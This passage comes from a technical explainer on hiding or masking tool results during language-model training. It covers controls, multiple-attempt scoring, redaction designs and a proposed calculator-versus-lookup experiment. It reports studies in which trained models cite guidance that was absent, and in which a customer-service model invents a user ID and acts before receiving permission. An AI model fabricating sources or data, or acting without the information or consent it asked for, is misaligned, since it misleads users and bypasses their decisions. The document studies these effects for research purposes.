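| Mathematics with the interpreter | 52.4 | 44.4 |

After training in plain language, the model called the interpreter in 14.4% of attempts, down from 70.4%, and its accuracy with the interpreter available more than doubled. Its accuracy without the interpreter hardly changed, so it had mostly stopped making calls that lowered its accuracy rather than learned to do the interpreter's work. The model trained with the interpreter had the results in its context but wasn't scored on them. Its accuracy rose 36 points with the interpreter and only 2 without it, as expected from the copying argument.

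### A control without the tool

A rise in the tool-free score may come from practice on the questions, so the developer needs a control, a copy of the model that gets the same questions and the same amount of training but never has the tool. The scores below are invented and all represent tests with the calculator off.

| | Before training (%) | Trained with the calculator (%) | Trained without it (%) |
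|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 55 | 54 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 38 |

The control in the last column shows that Model A absorbed almost nothing and Model B absorbed a lot, the opposite of what the other columns suggest. Practice alone accounts for 24 points of Model A's 25-point gain. Model B's training damaged its arithmetic, perhaps by teaching it to answer too briefly, and the calculator made up for a loss of 12 points.

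Ma and colleagues found a real case like Model A when they trained models with and without their crop tool. At a typical checkpoint, the models' tool-free scores differed by just under 2 points, which is weak evidence of absorption. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that could never use its tools reached 58.1%, 1.1% below an agent that used them early in training and later stopped. The paper attributes the difference to early tool use, but ordinary variation between runs could explain it.

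Redacted records make it harder to choose a control, because the total of 1791 still reveals the calculator's result. A control trained on questions and totals tests whether the tool calls added anything. To test whether the calculator's results added anything, the developer needs a control that also leaves out the totals.

### New numbers, repeated attempts and leftover calls

The test should use numbers that never appeared together in training. If the training records contain 37*48, the developer should leave 48*37 out of the test as well, since it has the same answer. Near-copies cause the same problem with pictures, so Ma and colleagues removed any training image whose compact digital fingerprint almost matched that of a test image.

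Testing each question many times helps to separate a new ability from a more reliable old one. If a model is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that multiplies correctly once in 50 attempts scores 2% on single attempts, but has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 256. If training raises its single-attempt score to 60%, it may only have become more consistent. The chance of a lucky correct answer also grows with the number of attempts. A model that guesses evenly among a thousand totals will be right at least once in 256 attempts on 23% of questions, and one that guesses on a six-option multiple-choice test will almost always be right at least once.

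The control should get the same number of attempts. Cui and colleagues compared their model over 256 attempts with the original model, not with the one they had trained without tools. Their model kept its lead, which suggests that training added an ability, but this comparison doesn't show that the ability came from the tools.

Finally, the tester should count the tool calls that the model still writes. These calls can hide whatever arithmetic the model can do, as with the Countdown model that waited for a missing calculator. They can also be harmless. Cui's model kept writing requests after its tools were gone, apparently to state what to look for next, but disabling the tools and removing the instructions about them lowered its average accuracy by less than 1.6% in relative terms. A tester can tell these cases apart by scoring attempts with leftover calls separately from those without,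 and by checking how many ended without an answer.

### Five versions of the shop's record

The table lists five ways to treat the calculator's result. The last two columns are predictions based on the arguments so far, though the experiments described below provide evidence about some of them.

| Design | What the record contains | What training pushes the model to learn | What training value is lost |
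|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only the result | 37*48 → result removed; total 1791 | To multiply, or else to guess a plausible total | Practice in using a real result |
| Remove the result and all dependent text | 37*48 → result removed; total removed | To call the calculator | Practice in using a result and finishing the answer |
| Cut the record at the call | 37*48 | To call the calculator | Everything after the call, including any later calls |
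| Keep the result readable but unscored | 37*48 → 1776; total 1791 | To call the calculator, copy its result and add 15 | Practice in predicting results |
| Substitute a wrong result | 37*48 → 1420; total 1791 | To ignore the calculator and multiply or guess | The habit of using correct results |

### Removing context and keeping what depends on it

The closest evidence on removing only the result comes from an experiment with written instructions. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, had models attempt tasks with a page of guidance, called a skill, in the prompt. They kept the successful attempts and fine-tuned the same models on them, either with the skill readable but unscored or with the skill removed. They tested every model on simulated housework (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1), all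 without the skill.

Removing the skill during training gave higher success than leaving it readable in all six combinations of task and model size. The advantage was 3.8 to 8.0 points, though the two differences on shopping could be due to chance. It grew to between 11.0 and 28.8 points when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. These results support the view that a model learns more of its context when that context is removed during training.

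Even readable guidance left its mark. In a comparison on housework, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 773 successful attempts of each kind.

| Training | Success without the skill (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.4 |
| Attempts made without the skill | 54.7 |
| Attempts made with the skill, which stayed readable | 71.5 |
| Attempts made with the skill, which was then removed | 82.5 |

The control in the second row may be too weak, since the tasks the model could solve unaided were probably easier. A stronger control, reinforcement learning with no skill at any stage, did much better, reaching 92.0%. However, it took about 5.7 hours, compared with about 1.3 hours for fine-tuning on the full set of attempts. A skill is also easier to absorb than a calculator's results, because the same guidance applies to many tasks while the results differ from record to record.

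Removing the skill during training made the models more likely to cite guidance that wasn't there, as in "According to the skills, I should first locate the desklamp". Such references appeared in 12.2 to 46.0% of test attempts when the researchers had removed the skill, and in at most 2.2% when it had stayed readable.

The evidence on fabricated results included no such comparison. This one favours the view that removal teaches a model to write as if it had read something it hasn't. But citing an absent guide is less serious than inventing a bank balance, and the desk lamp sentence led to a sensible search. After later reinforcement learning that rewarded only success, the habit remained at 69 to 86% of its original rate.

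### Finding the dependent text

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the false references while keeping the useful behaviour. To find them, they measured how much more probable each token $y_t$ was with the skill in view:

$$\Delta_t=\log q(y_t\mid \text{with the skill})-\log q(y_t\mid \text{without it})$$

where $q$ is the model before fine-tuning. In the shop's record, a model that can't multiply might give 1791 a probability of 0.9 when it can read 1776 and 0.001 when it can't, a gap of 6.8. The gap for "with 15 for delivery" would be close to zero. It would also be close to zero for 1791 if the model could already multiply, in which case keeping the total would teach it little.

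A large gap doesn't always mark a false reference, because the skill also makes good plans more probable. The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier that combined the gap with the model's internal representation of each sentence, using examples that another model had labelled. They either left the selected sentences readable but unscored, or had a model rewrite them so that they would be true without the skill. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's results on shopping.

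| Training | Success without the skill (%) | Attempts citing an absent source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill readable | 35.4 | 1.4 |
| Skill removed | 39.2 | 46.0 |
| Skill removed, selected sentences unscored | 41.6 | 3.4 |
| Skill removed, selected sentences rewritten | 37.4 | 13.2 |
| Skill removed, random sentences unscored | 36.0 | 49.4 |

Leaving 893 selected sentences unscored, about 1.2% of the tokens, removed most of the false references without measurably reducing success. Leaving the same number of random sentences unscored did not reduce the false references. On housework tasks, telling the model not to mention the skill raised the share of training attempts with such references from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because the model began to write about the instruction.

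What to redact depends on the developer's aim. A developer who wants the shop's model to multiply could rewrite "the calculator gives 1776" as "37 times 48 is 1776", which keeps the number as a target and drops the claim that a calculator ran. If the calculator should keep doing the multiplication, the developer should remove every token with a large gap, including the total. These are predictions, because Liu's group removed only skills, not tool results.

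### Losing the history of earlier calls

In a longer record, later tool calls can also be dependent text. If the shop's model also used the calculator for the addition, its next call would be 1776+15. A developer who removed the results but kept the calls would leave 1776 as a scored target. Cutting the record at the first call avoids this, but then the model gets no practice making the later calls.

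*Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (Reddy B, Chatterjee and Bhatta, 2026) gives some idea of how much earlier tool calls and results help a model predict the next call. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on API-Bank, a collection of dialogues with calls to software services. One version kept the earlier calls and results in the prompt, and the other removed them. The model trained on four groups of services in turn, and the final test required the right service and exactly the right arguments.

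| Outcome on 440 test calls | History kept | History removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 251 | 172 |
| Right service, some or all arguments wrong | 76 | 121 |
| Wrong service | 12 | 102 |
| Malformed or no call | 101 | 45 |

Averaged over the four groups, exact accuracy was 56.9% with the history and 39.2% without it. With the history, 77% of calls to the right service had exactly the right arguments, compared with 59% without it. Some of those arguments were probably values that an earlier call had returned, which a model could not work out without the history.

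The experiment doesn't measure absorption, and it can't show how much redaction during training harms learning. The researchers removed the history from the test prompts as well, so the lower score partly reflects answering with less information. Training with redacted histories and testing with full ones would isolate the effect on learning. The pilot also used a single random seed, and the version with the history was trained on 25.1% more tokens.

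### Masking parts of a call

A developer who redacts by pattern matching could also disrupt the tool calls. Kong and colleagues tested this by changing which parts of a call the teacher graded, while leaving the tools' results readable and ungraded. They trained models on housework and tested them on customer service. When the teacher graded everything in a call except its opening and closing markers, 4,424 of 15,441 calls (29%) were not valid JSON, the format the tools required. When the teacher graded no part of the call, 33 of 11,905 (0.3%) were invalid.

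It therefore seems safer to score either all of a call or none of it. The two models' calls were well-formed, but the models completed 4.9% and 3.0% of the customer-service tasks, compared with 11.5% for a model trained for the same time with every token scored.

After longer training on housework with every token graded, the model had a larger problem. It often asked a customer for a user ID and called the lookup tool in the same turn, in one case using an example ID from the tool's instructions. In 55.8% of attempts, it made a call that depended on information or permission it had asked for but not yet received. So a model can learn to make up values even when no tool results are hidden during training, if its training tasks never require it to wait for a person.

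### Leaving a result in the record, right or wrong

Keeping the correct result readable but unscored loses the least. *AgentTune* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on a larger model's records of legal research. The smaller model answered 45.8% of questions correctly on the CUAD test when the retrieved passages were unscored, 4.8 points more than when it was also trained on the passages. Like the scores in the search experiments, these results measure task performance, not absorption.

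The effect of a wrong result depends on what follows it. Suppose the record gives 1420 for 37*48 but still ends with the correct total, 1791. If the wrong numbers are random, they help predict the total no more than a placeholder would, so the model has the same reason to learn multiplication. But 1420 looks just like a real result, so the model may learn to ignore the calculator even when it is right. If the wrong results follow a pattern, such as always being 10 too low, the model can learn to correct them instead of learning to multiply.

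If the developer also changes the total to 1435, copying the calculator's result works again, so the model has little reason to multiply and learns to use whatever the calculator returns. Training the model to predict the 1420 itself would be training it on false arithmetic. These are also predictions. The nearest result is from Zhang and colleagues, whose model solved fewer terminal tasks after it was trained to predict outputs taken from other records.

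### An experiment to separate the four views

A direct test would compare two tools under the same set of designs. Each would take a pair of numbers and return one number. The calculator would return the pair's product. The lookup table would contain the same products, shuffled at random among the pairs, so both tools would return the same numbers equally often, but only the calculator's results could be computed from the pair. The trajectories would otherwise be identical, including the 15 added at the end.

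For each tool, the experimenter would train copies of one small model on the five designs above, on records with the result readable and scored, and on questions and totals without any calls. The copies trained on scored calculator results are essential because if they don't learn to multiply, the task is too hard for the model, and the other copies' failures are weak evidence about redaction. Mixing short and long numbers would make success more likely. Every copy should also be trained on some plain addition, so that a model trained on cut records still learns to finish an answer.

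The tests would cover number pairs from the training records and new pairs, with the tool on, with the tool off, and with a tool that reports success but returns no value. The four views predict different patterns of results.

| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Hiding results keeps the skill out | With the calculator off, copies trained on readable, unscored results multiply new numbers no better than the original model, while copies trained on scored results do |
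| Hiding results puts the skill in | Copies that lost only the result multiply new numbers well, and copies that also lost the total do not |
| Hiding results changes little | Whether the result was present or removed makes little difference to any score, as long as the calls are intact |
| Hiding results teaches invention | When the lookup returns no value, copies that lost only the result state made-up numbers more often than copies that could read it |

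More than one view could be right, because removing the result might teach a model to multiply when the tool is a calculator but to make up answers when it is a lookup table. The experiment therefore needs both tools. Copies of the model trained with only the result removed should also be compared with copies trained on just the questions and totals. If they score the same, the calls themselves added nothing, much as TextCall's emptied calls did almost as well as full ones.

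The lookup table would also expose faults in the test. A model can only guess the entry for a new pair, so a score above chance on new pairs would mean that test answers had leaked into training. The score on pairs from the training records would show how much the model had memorised.

The experiment would need about 1,000 new pairs per test, so that two equally good models scoring near 50% would differ by more than 4 points by chance only about one time in 20. It would also need several random seeds, since success in Deng's multiplication runs depended on the seed. Testing seven versions of the records with each of two tools and five seeds would take 70 training runs.
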